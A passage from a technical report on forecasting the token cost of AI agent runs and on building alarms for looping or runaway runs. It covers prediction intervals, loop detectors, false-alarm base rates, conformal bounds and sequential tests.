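The rule is exact for completed calls, but a forecast needs values of n, g and b for future calls. TokenCast predicts them with decision-tree models trained on finished runs. One model predicts the remaining cost directly. Others predict the next segment and the rest of the run, and the rule joins these predictions into a second forecast. A final model combines the two forecasts. On coding tasks, the direct forecast was more accurate before the run, and the segment forecast was more accurate once some calls had finished and their effect on the context was known.

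After a call, the useful inputs include the size of the latest request, the number of unfinished items on the agent's to-do list, and the number of calls since the agent last made progress, defined as an edit, a test, a change to the to-do list or a completed item. By this definition, an agent that keeps rerunning the same failing test makes progress at every call, so the definition wouldn't work as a check for loops, though it may be good enough for predicting cost.

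### Errors before and during a run

Ouyang and colleagues collected 11,712 runs of 240 tasks by six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and the small Llama-3.2-3B, in two agent programs. The tasks were 144 coding problems from SWE-bench Verified and 96 questions that required searching, general knowledge or reading long documents. They tested TokenCast only on tasks outside its training data. They compared it with the agents' own estimates, adapted versions of three methods designed to predict the length of a single reply, and the median cost of past runs.

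GPT-5.4's coding runs used 475,600 tokens on average. TokenCast's forecasts were off by an average of 144,000 tokens before the run and 80,000 after completed calls. The average error fell from 152,000 to 126,000 for the agent's own estimates, and from 179,000 to 130,000 for the median of past runs.

For forecasts made before the run, the best rival method beat TokenCast in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and task collection, and TokenCast's error was 2.2% higher on average. For forecasts made after completed calls, TokenCast beat the best rival in all 24, and its error was 27.8% lower on average. This comparison is demanding because the best rival could be a different method for each combination.

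Forecasts improve during a run partly because there is less left to predict. For GPT-5.4's coding runs, TokenCast's average error was 30.3% of the average total cost when it forecast before the run, and 27.9% of the average remaining cost when it forecast after completed calls. For Qwen3.8-27B, the error rose from 31.4% to 33.9%. TokenCast's error was therefore about as large relative to the remaining cost as it had been relative to the total, much like the error in the software managers' schedule estimates that Little studied. The agents' own estimates got worse by this measure, from 32.0% to 44.0% for GPT-5.4, which is why TokenCast's lead grew.

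### How often the ranges held

Ouyang and colleagues tested 90% prediction intervals on repeated runs of 48 of the tasks. Widths in the table are averages, in tokens.

| When the forecast was made | TokenCast: coverage | TokenCast: width | Agent's own range: coverage | Agent's own range: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 82.0% | 752,500 | 52.7% | 354,300 |
| Before a call | 89.8% | 315 | 73.0% | 223 |
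| During a call | 92.8% | 319 | 75.2% | 237 |
| After a call | 91.2% | 379,100 | 77.0% | 232,000 |

When TokenCast forecasts after completed calls, its 90% ranges contain the actual cost close to 90% of the time. Its forecasts before a run fall short of 90%, even though the average range is wider than the full cost of an average GPT-5.4 coding run. When software professionals were asked for 90% ranges, theirs usually contained the actual value 64% to 81% of the time, so TokenCast did slightly better than the professionals when forecasting before a run and clearly better during one.

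The ranges for single calls are narrow because the size of the request is already known, and requests make up 99% of the tokens in GPT-5.4's coding runs. These ranges are of little use for predicting how many more calls the agent will make.

Ouyang and colleagues don't separately report how many runs exceeded the range set beforehand, so the share could be anywhere from 0% to 18%. Their calibration step doesn't balance misses above and below the range, because it widens both ends by the same number of tokens even if costs have a long upper tail.

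The misses were also large. The study reports an interval score, which is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which actual token use falls outside it. The study's averages imply that runs outside TokenCast's original range missed it by about 220,000 tokens on average, and runs outside the agents' own ranges missed by about 315,000.

The 91.2% after completed calls is a share of forecasts, not of runs. A run with 20 updates produces 20 ranges, any of which could miss the actual cost, so the share of runs with at least one miss could be much higher than 8.8%.

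Two runs that Ouyang and colleagues trace in detail suggest how an alarm would behave. In one, GPT-5.4 was fixing a bug in a Python library, and the original forecast was 194,638 tokens with an upper bound of 333,912. After the fourteenth call, the agent failed to reproduce the bug because of an incompatibility with another library, and the forecast rose to 281,746 tokens with an upper bound of 368,259. One call later the agent had found a workaround, and the run ended at 243,371 tokens. An alarm set to go off when the new central forecast exceeded the original upper bound would not have gone off, but one that used the new upper bound would have done so just before the agent solved the problem.

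In the other run, Qwen3.8-27B had to answer a question about a long document. It had its answer after one call but couldn't save it, because a placeholder file with the same name already existed. Replacing the file and checking the result took five more calls, which used 656,000 more tokens because each call reread about 130,000. The forecast rose from 526,384 tokens to 908,362, nearly setting off a false alarm by passing the original upper bound of 919,648. The run used 787,465 tokens in total.

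### New tasks, models and agent programs

TokenCast learns from past runs, so Ouyang and colleagues also tested it on work unlike its training data. Using published runs of assistant tasks from ten application areas, they trained it on nine areas and tested it on the tenth. Its forecasts after completed calls had 1.47 times the error of the agent's own forecasts. Adding 20 tasks from the new area to the training data lowered that ratio to 0.85. An operator with a new kind of work would therefore do better to ask the agent for forecasts at first, and switch to TokenCast after collecting runs from about 20 tasks.

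Changing the model was harder to correct for. When the model was missing from the training data, TokenCast's error for the next call was 1.02 times the error from simply predicting that model's median. After 20 tasks with the model, the ratio fell only to 0.95. TokenCast's predictions of how much output a new model would write in the rest of the run were no better than the median, even after 20 tasks. Neither test covers the total remaining cost with a new model, which an operator would want to know when a provider releases an upgrade.

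TokenCast's accuracy also depended on which agent program its training runs came from. On runs in OpenHands, one of the two programs, its error after completed calls was 0.75 times the median's when it had trained on OpenHands runs, and 0.96 times when it had trained only on runs in the other program.

Longer tasks increased forecast errors less. When TokenCast trained on the shorter four-fifths of the coding tasks and predicted the longest fifth, its errors before the run were only 7.8% higher than with a random split. But all these tasks are short by current standards. GPT-5.4's median coding run used about 250,000 to 310,000 tokens, depending on the program, compared with a median of 7.6 million in SWE-Marathon.

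All the transfer tests measured average error, so they don't show whether a 90% range still contains the actual cost 90% of the time after such a change. Ouyang and colleagues also switched off child agents and the shortening of long contexts in all their own runs. Both features can change costs abruptly, and many operators leave them on.

### Stopping runs that will exceed a budget

Ouyang and colleagues replayed 288 GPT-5.4 coding runs to see whether TokenCast could save tokens under a budget cap. They set seven budgets, ranging from 174,000 tokens, enough for about 30% of the runs, to 604,000, enough for about 90%. An ordinary cap lets a run use its whole budget before stopping it. With TokenCast, a controller stopped the run as soon as the tokens already used plus a chosen percentile of the predicted remaining tokens exceeded the budget.

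At every budget, the same share of runs reached their natural end under both policies, and TokenCast used 21.3% fewer tokens on average. The reduction was 34.6% at the smallest budget and 7.8% at the largest. If the same runs finished under both policies, the controller must have stopped the others after they had used between 56% and 64% of the budget, on average, which would give an operator a useful early warning.

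However, the replay counted a run as complete if it reached the end of its recording, even if the agent had not fixed the bug. GPT-5.4 solved only 36% to 41% of these tasks. Nobody knows how many of the stopped runs would have succeeded, or how many of the completed ones were worth paying for.

The replay tested the prediction of high cost, which is a different problem from detecting runaway behavior. At the middle budget, the controller stopped about 40% of the runs, most of which were presumably ordinary work. At the largest budget, the setting closest to an overrun alarm, it still stopped one run in ten. Ouyang and colleagues didn't label any runs as runaway, so we can't tell from their coverage and savings figures how many runaway runs an alarm would catch or how many of its alarms would be false.

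In the same replay, repeatedly asking the agent to update its cost estimate used an average of 166,000 tokens per run, more than the work itself. Total spending was higher than with an ordinary cap at all seven budgets.

### Asking the agent whether to continue

Lin and colleagues' agents gave poor ranges for the remaining cost. The researchers also let the agents declare a task impossible at any turn, and an operator could stop a run at the first such declaration.

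In a replay of the recorded runs, this rule saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 stopped 124 of its 215 failed runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 stopped 62 of its 169.

Lin and colleagues report false-abort rates of 2.2% for Opus and 6.6% for GPT-5.2, measured as shares of the individual checks made during successful runs. A single false abort stops a run, so the share of successful runs stopped could be higher. The drop in success rate is a better measure of the harm from false aborts.

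The declarations also came late. On runs that went on to fail, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was used. Their judgments didn't reliably improve as they saw more of a run. On the box-pushing puzzle, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged feasibility much better over the whole run than on its first turn, but Qwen3-235B did worse on the software repairs.

In the warehouse simulation, which always lasts 12 turns, Lin and colleagues compared the agents' estimates with a simple projection from average spending per turn. The agents were usually better at predicting their use of warehouse space, but the projection was often about as good at predicting spending. The projection relied on a fixed number of turns, whereas an operator of a coding agent doesn't know how many turns a run will take.

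Declaring a task impossible is closer to judging progress than forecasting its cost is. But failed runs and runaway runs are different groups. For example, an agent that confidently submits a wrong answer after three calls has failed without running away.

### When a single reply runs long

A run can also go wrong within a single call if the model does not stop writing. Researchers began studying the length of single replies before they studied the cost of whole runs, mainly because companies that serve models want to schedule requests efficiently.

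A model's replies to the same prompt can vary in length. In *Robust Length Prediction*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) sent each prompt to the same model 16 times. For six prompts they present as representative, the longest reply was between 2 and 4 times the median. They describe the distributions as consistent with a heavy tail, so they trained their predictors on several replies per prompt instead of one.

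One version learned the median length, which a few very long replies hardly affect. That suits scheduling, but an alarm most needs the information about very long replies that the median leaves out. Another version learned the whole distribution of the 16 lengths. It had the lowest average error of the methods tested, but Wang and colleagues scored it on how close it came to the median, so its accuracy in the upper tail is unknown. Sixteen replies are also too few to give a good estimate of the length that one reply in twenty exceeds.

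A forecast can also use the model's internal state while it writes. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained simple linear predictors of reply length on the internal activations of several open models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On ordinary questions, predictors that used only the prompt had between 57% and 88% of the error of always guessing the median length. Predicting the remaining length from activations during the reply was usually more accurate than subtracting the length already written from the first estimate.

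The forecast also rose when a model began revising its reasoning. In one small model's answers to school math problems, the predicted remaining length increased by 73 tokens on average when the model wrote "Wait", but barely changed at comparable points elsewhere. In one example, chosen to illustrate the effect, it rose from 71 to 277 tokens, still far below the roughly 800 that remained.

This work can't show whether such a predictor would detect a reply that never ends. Merzouk and colleagues cut replies off at 1,024 tokens and excluded every reply that reached the limit, because they couldn't know its true length. Any runaway replies would therefore have been excluded. For one model, this removed less than 1% of replies to school math problems but 31% to 37.5% of replies to long reasoning problems. The method also needs access to the model's activations, which customers of hosted models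 don't normally have.

### Detecting loops directly

A loop detector detects repetition in the log, so it doesn't need a cost forecast. Some detectors have no published false-alarm rate, and the published rates measure different things.

The simplest case is repeated text within one reply. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) checked a detector against human reviewers, who saw only the text. The detector flagged 5 of 37 normal outputs and missed 8 of 44 repetitive ones. The missed outputs repeated long blocks or varied the wording slightly. A more conservative detector flagged only one normal output but missed 18 repetitive ones. The sample was selected partly on the detector's own results, so these rates wouldn't carry over to everyday use.

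Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed figures for whole runs in *Automata from Agent Traces*. They reduced each run to a sequence of action types, such as searching, editing and running code. Their monitor follows the sequence and raises an alarm when the *cycle rate*, a measure of how much the agent returns to the same types of action, passes a threshold. They judged the alarms by whether the run eventually failed.

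The coding agent SWE-agent failed on 84.3% of its runs. The main version of the monitor caught 95.5% of these failures, and 85.9% of its alarms were on failing runs. Raising an alarm on every run would have been right almost as often. The figures imply that the monitor also flagged about 84% of the successful runs.

Cho and colleagues also tried the cycle rate alone at four thresholds. The last column of the table is calculated from their results.

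| Cycle-rate threshold | Failing runs flagged | Alarms that were on failing runs | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 85.2% | 86.4% | about 72% |
| 0.842 | 65.3% | 90.5% | about 37% |
| 0.917 | 38.9% | 95.6% | about 10% |
| 0.957 | 11.3% | 100% | 0% |

The strictest threshold is the most interesting for an operator because it produced no false alarms. But the test included only about 63 successful runs, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 5%. The threshold also missed most of the stuck agents. Cho and colleagues classed 44% of the failures as stuck, with runs of around 99 steps. The other failures were shorter runs that ended normally with a wrong answer. Even if every alarm at the strictest threshold was on a stuck run, it caught only about a quarter of the stuck runs.

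The threshold would need resetting for other kinds of work. Failing SWE-agent runs returned to earlier action types about twice as often as successful ones. On WebArena's web-browsing tasks, however, successful runs did this more often than failing ones, probably because going back and trying another page is a sensible way to search a website. In a simulated retail customer-service task, a run flagged by the monitor was slightly less likely to be failing than a run picked at random.

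The strict test in *DeLoop* should be less prone to this error because it requires both the same call and the same result, so a page that has changed since the last visit doesn't count as a repeat.

More false alarms are acceptable from a detector if acting on one does little harm. An unnecessary message to an agent uses a few tokens, whereas an unnecessary stop can waste the whole run. The monitor in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) watches SWE-agent for repeating cycles of actions and sends the agent a message when it finds one. Agents with the monitor solved more tasks at lower cost, which is good evidence that the messages help overall but doesn't show how many of them interrupted an agent that was doing fine.

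Some loops can be prevented before the agent starts. Hou and colleagues built a scanner that looks for missing limits in program code. Of its 74 alarms, 68 (about 92%) were confirmed faults. In the other six cases, the program did have a limit, but in a place where the scanner couldn't recognize it, such as a default setting of three iterations. A comparison with two other tools turned up seven faults that the scanner had missed.

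*TokenEconomizer* (2026) uses a language model to check possible loops flagged by a rule-based trigger. The model reads a digest containing the last 24 actions and running counts of edits, test runs and repeated identical failures. It is instructed to report a loop only for a clear, repetitive dead end, and to let the agent continue if there is any sign of progress, such as a change in the error messages. An operator could use a cost overrun as the trigger, so that an expensive but productive run would get a quick check instead of an interruption. However, the digest leaves out the contents of files, so the model can't assess whether repeated edits to a file have improved it.

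## How many alarms will be false, in theory

The forecasting trials can't show how many alarms would be false, but an operator can estimate the number from how common runaway runs are, what share of them the alarm catches, and what share of normal runs set it off. A *normal run* here is any run that isn't runaway, however expensive.

### Rare events and frequent alarms

Computer security ran into this problem with alarms for break-ins. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small office network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. If a detector catches both intrusions and wrongly flags one normal event in 100,000, it raises about one false alarm a day, and two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one normal event in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms are real.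 An error rate of one in 1,000 is far too high when intrusions are this rare.

The calculation uses Bayes' rule. If p is the base rate, d is the share of runaway runs that set off the alarm and f is the share of normal runs that do, then

precision = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f).

Suppose an operator starts 10,000 agent runs, of which 10 are runaway, and the alarm catches all 10. The alarm goes off when a run's cost passes an upper bound that 5% of normal runs exceed. About 500 of the 9,990 normal runs will therefore set it off, so only 10 of about 510 alarms will be correct, a precision of about 2%.

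All of these numbers are assumptions. The 5% would hold for a calibrated 95% upper bound, but TokenCast's forecasts before a run were less well calibrated than that, and 18% of costs fell outside a 90% range. If half of those misses were above the range, 9% of normal runs would set off the alarm, giving about 900 false alarms and a precision of 1.1%. With a bound that only 0.1% of normal runs exceed, there would be about 10 false alarms, and half of all alarms would be real. The table also shows the results if 200 of the 10,000 runs are runaway.

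| Normal runs above the bound | False alarms, 10 runaway runs | Precision | False alarms, 200 runaway runs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 899 | 1.1% | 882 | 18% |
| 5% | 500 | 2.0% | 490 | 29% |
| 1% | 100 | 9.1% | 98 | 67% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 50% | 10 | 95% |

The same forecast therefore produces much more reliable alarms for an operator whose agents often loop. But the base rate is hard to measure. If one run in 1,000 is runaway, an operator would have to read thousands of randomly chosen logs to find more than a few.

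Catching more runaway runs improves precision only slightly. If the 5% alarm caught only five of the 10 runaway runs, its precision would fall from 2% to 1%. The false-alarm rate can change by a much larger factor, and lowering it from 5% to 0.1% raises precision from 2% to 50%.

Even an alarm with 2% precision cuts the number of logs to read from 10,000 to 510. If a second, automatic check flagged all 10 runaway runs among those and wrongly flagged 5% of the 500 normal ones, 25 false alarms would remain and precision would rise to 29%. This assumes the check is at least as accurate on expensive normal runs as on cheap ones. Expensive runs tend to contain more repeated views and edits, so a check for repetition would probably do worse on them. If it wrongly flagged 30% of the 500, precision would be only 6%.

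Axelsson distinguished detectors that look for known signs of an attack from *anomaly detectors*, which flag anything unusual. An overrun alarm is an anomaly detector, while a loop detector is closer to the first kind. Axelsson's example required a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. In the published test results he compared with that target, the anomaly detectors' rates were at least ten times too high. The best detectors of known signs came close to the target, but in the largest test, detectors of this kind caught far fewer attacks when the attacks were new.

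### How much history a strict bound needs

An operator can get a 99.9% bound from past runs without assuming that costs follow any particular curve. The method is *split conformal prediction*, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain for prediction problems in general. For agent costs it could work as follows:

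1. Build the forecast from one set of past runs.
2. Take n other past runs that played no part in building it, and divide each run's actual cost by its forecast cost.
3. Sort these ratios from lowest to highest and pick the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of normal runs that may exceed the bound.
4. Multiply the forecast for each new run by that ratio.

With 99 past runs and α = 5%, the position is 95. If the 95th ratio is 2.4, a run forecast to cost $5 gets a bound of $12.

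If the new run is comparable to the past ones, its ratio is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among them, so the chance that it lands above the 95th is at most 5%. This guarantee holds even if the forecast is poor, but the ratios then vary widely, which makes the bound loose. Jørgensen and Sjøberg's method of building ranges from past errors is the same except for the small correction that uses n + 1 instead of n.

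A finite 99.9% bound requires at least 999 past runs. With fewer, the position, 0.999 × (n + 1), is greater than n, so the procedure returns an infinite bound, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. With exactly 999, the bound is the highest ratio in the set.

A bound set by a single extreme run depends heavily on luck. The 0.1% false-alarm rate is an average over many operators, each with their own 999 past runs. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates give a formula for how the rate varies, which implies that about one operator in seven would have a rate above 0.2%, more than twice what was planned. By contrast, with 1,000 past runs, the actual coverage of a 90% range is usually between 88% and 92%.

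Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, a method for flagging agent runs that are going to fail, give the number of past runs needed for more certainty:

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α),

where δ is the risk that the false-alarm rate is higher than α. To be 95% sure that no more than 0.1% of normal runs exceed the bound, an operator needs 2,995 past runs.

The calibration runs also have to be normal. If one run in 1,000 is runaway, a set of 999 unlabeled runs has a 63% chance of containing at least one. If that runaway run has the highest ratio, it sets the bound, and the alarm will miss later runaway runs that overspend by less. Somebody should read at least the logs of the most expensive runs before using those runs for calibration.

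The upper end also needs to be calibrated separately, which TokenCast doesn't do. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates describe a version that calibrates each end separately and limits how often the actual value falls beyond each one. An operator who only wants an alarm can calibrate just the upper end.

The guarantee is an average over all runs, so coverage can be very poor on some of them. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population in which the ranges always hold for 90% of people and never for the other 10%, which still gives the promised 90% coverage overall. Suppose 1,000 of the operator's 9,990 normal runs are hard tasks. The 500 false alarms from a 95% bound could all come from those, so half of the hard runs would set off the alarm and none of the easy ones would. If the alarm also stopped the run, it would mostly destroy the most expensive work.

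No method can guarantee the same coverage for every possible input without further assumptions, so an operator has to measure how uneven the coverage is (*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, 2025). One simple measure is the lowest coverage among groups of tasks. An operator can also calibrate each group separately, but this takes much more data. With 10 kinds of task, a 99.9% bound for each would need 9,990 past runs in total. The groups must also be based on something the operator knows before the run, and even experts' ratings of difficulty were a weak guide to token use in Bai and colleagues' study.

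All of this assumes that new runs resemble the old ones, which stops being true when normal spending shifts.

### Why high spending is weak evidence

Even a correct bound is hard to interpret if normal costs have a heavy tail. The standard model of such a tail is the *Pareto law*, the power law that Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted to large project overruns. Under a Pareto law with exponent a, the share of runs that cost more than x is proportional to x^−a. (Flyvbjerg and colleagues' α of 2.3 describes the density, and corresponds to a = 1.3.)

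Runs that have already cost x have an average final cost of x·a/(a − 1), provided a is greater than 1, so their average remaining cost is

x / (a − 1).

With a = 1.5, the expected further cost is 2x. A run that has cost $10 will cost another $20 on average, and one that has cost $100 will cost another $200. A few enormous runs account for much of that average, and half of the runs that reach $100 stop before $159. Still, a normal run that has spent a lot can be expected to spend a lot more, just as a looping run would.

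Suppose that normal costs above the 95% bound in the example with 10,000 runs follow this law with a = 1.5, and the 10 runaway runs keep spending until somebody stops them. Raising the threshold then has the following effect.

| Threshold | Normal runs that pass it | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 95% bound | 5% | 500 | 2% |
| 2 times the bound | 1.8% | 177 | 5% |
| 4 times | 0.63% | 62 | 14% |
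| 8 times | 0.22% | 22 | 31% |
| 16 times | 0.08% | 8 | 56% |

The operator would have to let every loop spend almost 14 times the original bound before half of the alarms were real.

But if costs are lognormal and vary as little as they did when Smékal repeated the same tasks, raising the threshold by only about 50% cuts the share of normal runs above it from 5% to 0.1%. An operator who knows the typical cost of each task may therefore be able to treat high spending as strong evidence of runaway behavior, but not if the forecast leaves out large differences between tasks. In SWE-Marathon, which covered many projects and several agents, the average run used 3.6 times as many tokens as the median run.

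### Checking a run many times

An operator can compare spending with one fixed bound after every call without getting more false alarms than from a single check at the end of the run. Spending only goes up, so a run crosses the bound at most once, and only if its final cost is above the bound.

Most other checks don't have this property. A check on whether the latest call was unusually expensive, or whether the agent has made progress recently, has another chance of raising a false alarm each time it runs. If an operator runs 20 independent tests on each run, each with a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a normal run, then 64% of normal runs (1 − 0.95^20) will set off at least one alarm. Among 10,000 runs with 10 runaway ones, that would mean about 6,400 false alarms and a precision of 0.16%.

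Tests on the same run tend to give the same result, so the real share would be lower, but it can still be far above 5%. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested ways to detect changes in systems that use one language model to grade the output of another. A common test, applied to a moving window of recent results, raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged data streams from one dataset and 67% from another.

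The simplest remedy is to divide the acceptable false-alarm rate for a run by the number of tests. With 20 tests at 0.25% each, at most 5% of normal runs will set off an alarm, whether or not the tests are independent. But the operator has to know the number of tests in advance, and nobody knows how many calls an agent will make.

A *CUSUM chart*, short for cumulative sum, doesn't need a fixed number of tests. It belongs to a field that *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) traces back to work by Page in 1954, and it uses a running total that can't fall below zero:

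new total = max(0, old total + score − allowance).

Suppose a call scores 1 if it makes no progress and 0 if it does. About half the calls in a normal run make no progress, compared with nearly all in a loop. With an allowance of 0.7, each unproductive call adds 0.3 to the total and each productive call subtracts 0.7, so the total stays near zero in a normal run. An alarm set at 3 goes off after 10 unproductive calls in a row. Setting it at 6 reduces false alarms but doubles the delay to 20 calls. A CUSUM chart controls the average time between false alarms, so a normal run will set one off if it goes on long enough.

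A *test martingale* limits the chance that a normal run will ever set off an alarm, no matter how long the run lasts. It works like a series of bets that the run is looping, at odds that would be fair if the run were normal. The operator starts with an imaginary dollar and stakes the whole balance on each call. By *Ville's inequality*, if the run is normal, the chance of the balance ever reaching 1/α dollars is at most α. An alarm set at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of going off during a normal run.

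In the same example, suppose exactly half of the calls in a normal run and 90% of those in a loop are unproductive. An unproductive call multiplies the money by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and a productive call multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The average multiplier in a normal run is 1, so the bets are fair. If the agent loops from the start and every call is unproductive, the money passes $20 on the sixth call. Raising the threshold to $1,000 lowers the false-alarm rate by a factor of 50, to 0.1%, and delays the alarm by only six calls, to the twelfth.

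The delay is longer if the loop starts later. After 10 ordinary calls, five of them productive, less than one cent is left. The 5% alarm then needs 14 unproductive calls in a row instead of six, and the 0.1% alarm needs 21. A CUSUM chart avoids this extra delay because its total can't go below zero.

The operator may also be unsure what normal behavior looks like. For this case, *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) requires the false-alarm limit to hold for every process that the operator's model allows. If up to 60% of the calls in a normal run could be unproductive, each unproductive call would multiply the money by only 1.5, and a loop that began with the first call would take eight calls to detect instead of six.

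These examples treat calls as independent, but an agent working on a hard bug may have long unproductive stretches. Sadhuka and colleagues avoid this assumption by learning from labeled runs. A separate program scores the run after each action. Using a few hundred past runs, they estimate how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one. They find the highest value this estimate reached in each successful past run, and set a threshold that few of these maximums exceed.

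An operator could do the same with any measure that changes during a run, such as the revised forecast or the number of calls since the last progress. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes that a threshold calibrated this way can be lower than 1/α and catch more bad runs, but the guarantee is weaker because an unlucky set of past runs can make the threshold too low.

In tests on six datasets and three agents, Sadhuka and colleagues' method controlled false alarms better than the alternatives they tried. On one dataset, stopping the flagged runs preserved up to 90% of the agent's accuracy with 80% of the tokens. But the method was meant to detect failure, so stopping an agent that was about to give a wrong answer counted as a success even if the agent wasn't looping.

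*Who Drifted* also compared two of these approaches. A method related to test martingales raised false alarms on 3% of unchanged streams and detected 97% of the changes in one dataset and 83% to 100% in the other. A method related to the CUSUM chart had false-alarm rates of 8% and 3%, but it detected a subtle change only 8% of the time in one dataset and 40% in the other. It took about two and a half times as long to detect an artificial change.

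### When the forecast learns from the loop

Updating a forecast during a run can make a loop look normal. Ouyang and colleagues found that the number of calls without progress mattered almost as much to TokenCast's forecasts after each call as the size of the last request. This helps TokenCast predict the bill, because a stuck agent usually has a lot left to spend. But if the forecast rises while the agent is stuck, an alarm that compares spending with the latest forecast may never go off.

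Suppose the upper bound on a run's total cost is $10, and the agent starts to loop after spending $4. From then on, every new forecast puts the upper bound at $6 more than the agent has already spent. The bound is $10 when the agent has spent $4, $16 when it has spent $10, and $106 when it has spent $100, so spending never reaches it.

A more accurate forecast wouldn't solve this, because a perfect forecast of the final bill would include the cost of the loop, and no run would ever exceed it. For an alarm, the operator needs to forecast what the task should cost if the agent behaves normally, so runaway runs have to be kept out of the data used to build the forecast. Axelsson described a similar weakness in intrusion detectors that learn what is normal, because an attacker can gradually train them to accept an intrusion as ordinary activity. An operator who keeps retraining a forecast on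 unchecked logs could build runaway costs into it in the same way, even without an attacker.

The table compares three alarms on the looping run and on a hard but normal task that ends up costing $15. For the hard task, we assume that the forecast rises above $10 after the agent has spent $5 and found more work to do, and that the agent makes progress at least once for every $2 it spends.

| The alarm goes off when | Looping run | Hard task |
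|---|---|---|
| Spending passes the original $10 bound | Alarm at $10 | False alarm at $10 |
| The revised forecast of the total passes $10 | Alarm at $7 | False alarm at $5 |
| The agent spends more than $2 without progress | Alarm at $6 | No alarm |

The original bound is the easiest to calibrate, because each run can cross it only once. But it reacts slowly, and it misses a loop that ends before the run has cost $10.

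An alarm based on the revised total gives an earlier warning. The revised total includes the money already spent, so it can't be lower than the spending, and the alarm goes off on every run that would have passed the original bound. It also goes off on normal runs whose forecast rises temporarily. To keep false alarms at a planned rate, the operator would have to set the threshold using the highest forecast each past run reached.

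Spending per unit of progress is the only measure in the table that separates the loop from the hard task. It is also the hardest to define, and an agent waiting for a slow build or thinking through a difficult step could trigger a false alarm. The operator can make the measure more reliable by choosing a narrow sign of being stuck. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a guard that activates when an agent submits three or more answers in a row without running code between them. A small language model then compares the answers, and the guard stops the run if they are equivalent. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, the guard also counts submissions with other work between them, but it compares all the answers so that it won't penalize an agent for long exploratory calculations. The guard needs no cost forecast, but it detects only one kind of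 loop.

### What a miss and a check cost

How many false alarms an operator should accept depends on what it costs to check one and what it costs to miss a runaway run. Checking an alarm is worthwhile if

probability that the run is runaway × savings from stopping it > cost of the check.

If a check costs $5 and stopping a loop saves $1,000, an alarm is worth checking even if it has only a 0.5% chance of being real. If stopping the loop saves $50, the chance has to be at least 10%.

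The same reasoning can set the threshold. Suppose the 10,000 runs with a Pareto tail have a 95% bound of $10, a check costs $5, and each of the 10 loops stops as soon as it sets off the alarm. At a $10 threshold, checking the false alarms costs about $2,500 and the loops cost $100, for a total of $2,600. The total falls to about $1,080 at $20 and $710 at $40, then rises to $910 at $80 and $1,640 at $160. The $40 threshold is the cheapest of these even though six out of seven of its alarms are false, so a high share of false alarms doesn't always mean the threshold is bad.

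A budget cap should be higher. If stopping a normal run wastes everything it has spent so far, the cap that costs least overall in this example is about $85.

The alarm threshold should be lower if a runaway run can do damage beyond its own bill or spend a lot before anybody responds. The accounting agent that spent about $50,000 in under an hour would have cost its owner more than $8,000 during a ten-minute wait for someone to respond.

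These calculations assume that somebody checks every alarm with equal care. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Anyone who sets a threshold at which six alarms in seven are false may therefore need an automatic check to handle most of the alarms.

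### The halting problem

A perfect monitor would predict whether a run will ever finish, and wouldn't need a threshold. No monitor can do this for every program, a result known as the *halting problem* that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936.

To prove this, suppose a procedure could always tell whether a program will eventually halt. Someone could then write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and does the opposite of what it predicts. The program would run forever if the procedure predicts that it will halt, and halt if the procedure predicts that it will run forever. The prediction is wrong either way, so the procedure can't exist.

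An agent that can write and run code can run any program, so predicting whether its run will end is at least as hard as predicting whether any given program will end. No method can do that for every program, although the proof assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so a checker could in principle go through them all, but there are far too many for that to be practical.

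Operators also need to know more than whether a run will halt. A run can make 400 useless calls and then halt, and an agent that watches a server for faults is supposed to keep going.

The proof only rules out a procedure that is right about every program. Limits are still possible because they need no prediction. If an agent program allows at most 500 calls and puts a time limit on each one, the run will end. Common tools for building agents, including LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK, all let developers limit the number of steps.

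Hou and colleagues point out that developers sometimes omit these limits or put them where they don't cover the code that repeats. Their scanner finds such gaps, which is much easier than predicting whether a loop will end. They exclude cases in which an agent makes no progress but the code doesn't show it. Detecting those cases requires evidence from the run itself, and a statistical test can use that evidence if the operator accepts that the test will sometimes be wrong.

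## Where false alarms come from in deployed systems

A cost limit based on last quarter's records works only if normal spending has stayed about the same. At companies that use agents heavily, spending changed so quickly in 2026 that a fixed limit would have been out of date within weeks.

### When normal spending doubles every month

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and its November follow-up report how much the company's researchers use coding agents, valued at the API prices that outside customers pay. The median researcher used $162 worth a day in July 2026, more than $600 in mid-August and $2,400 in October. According to the investor Tunguz, the figure in late March was $14. The research group Epoch AI fitted trend lines to this growth, allowing the slope to change partway, and found that use was doubling roughly every month (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly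 every month*).

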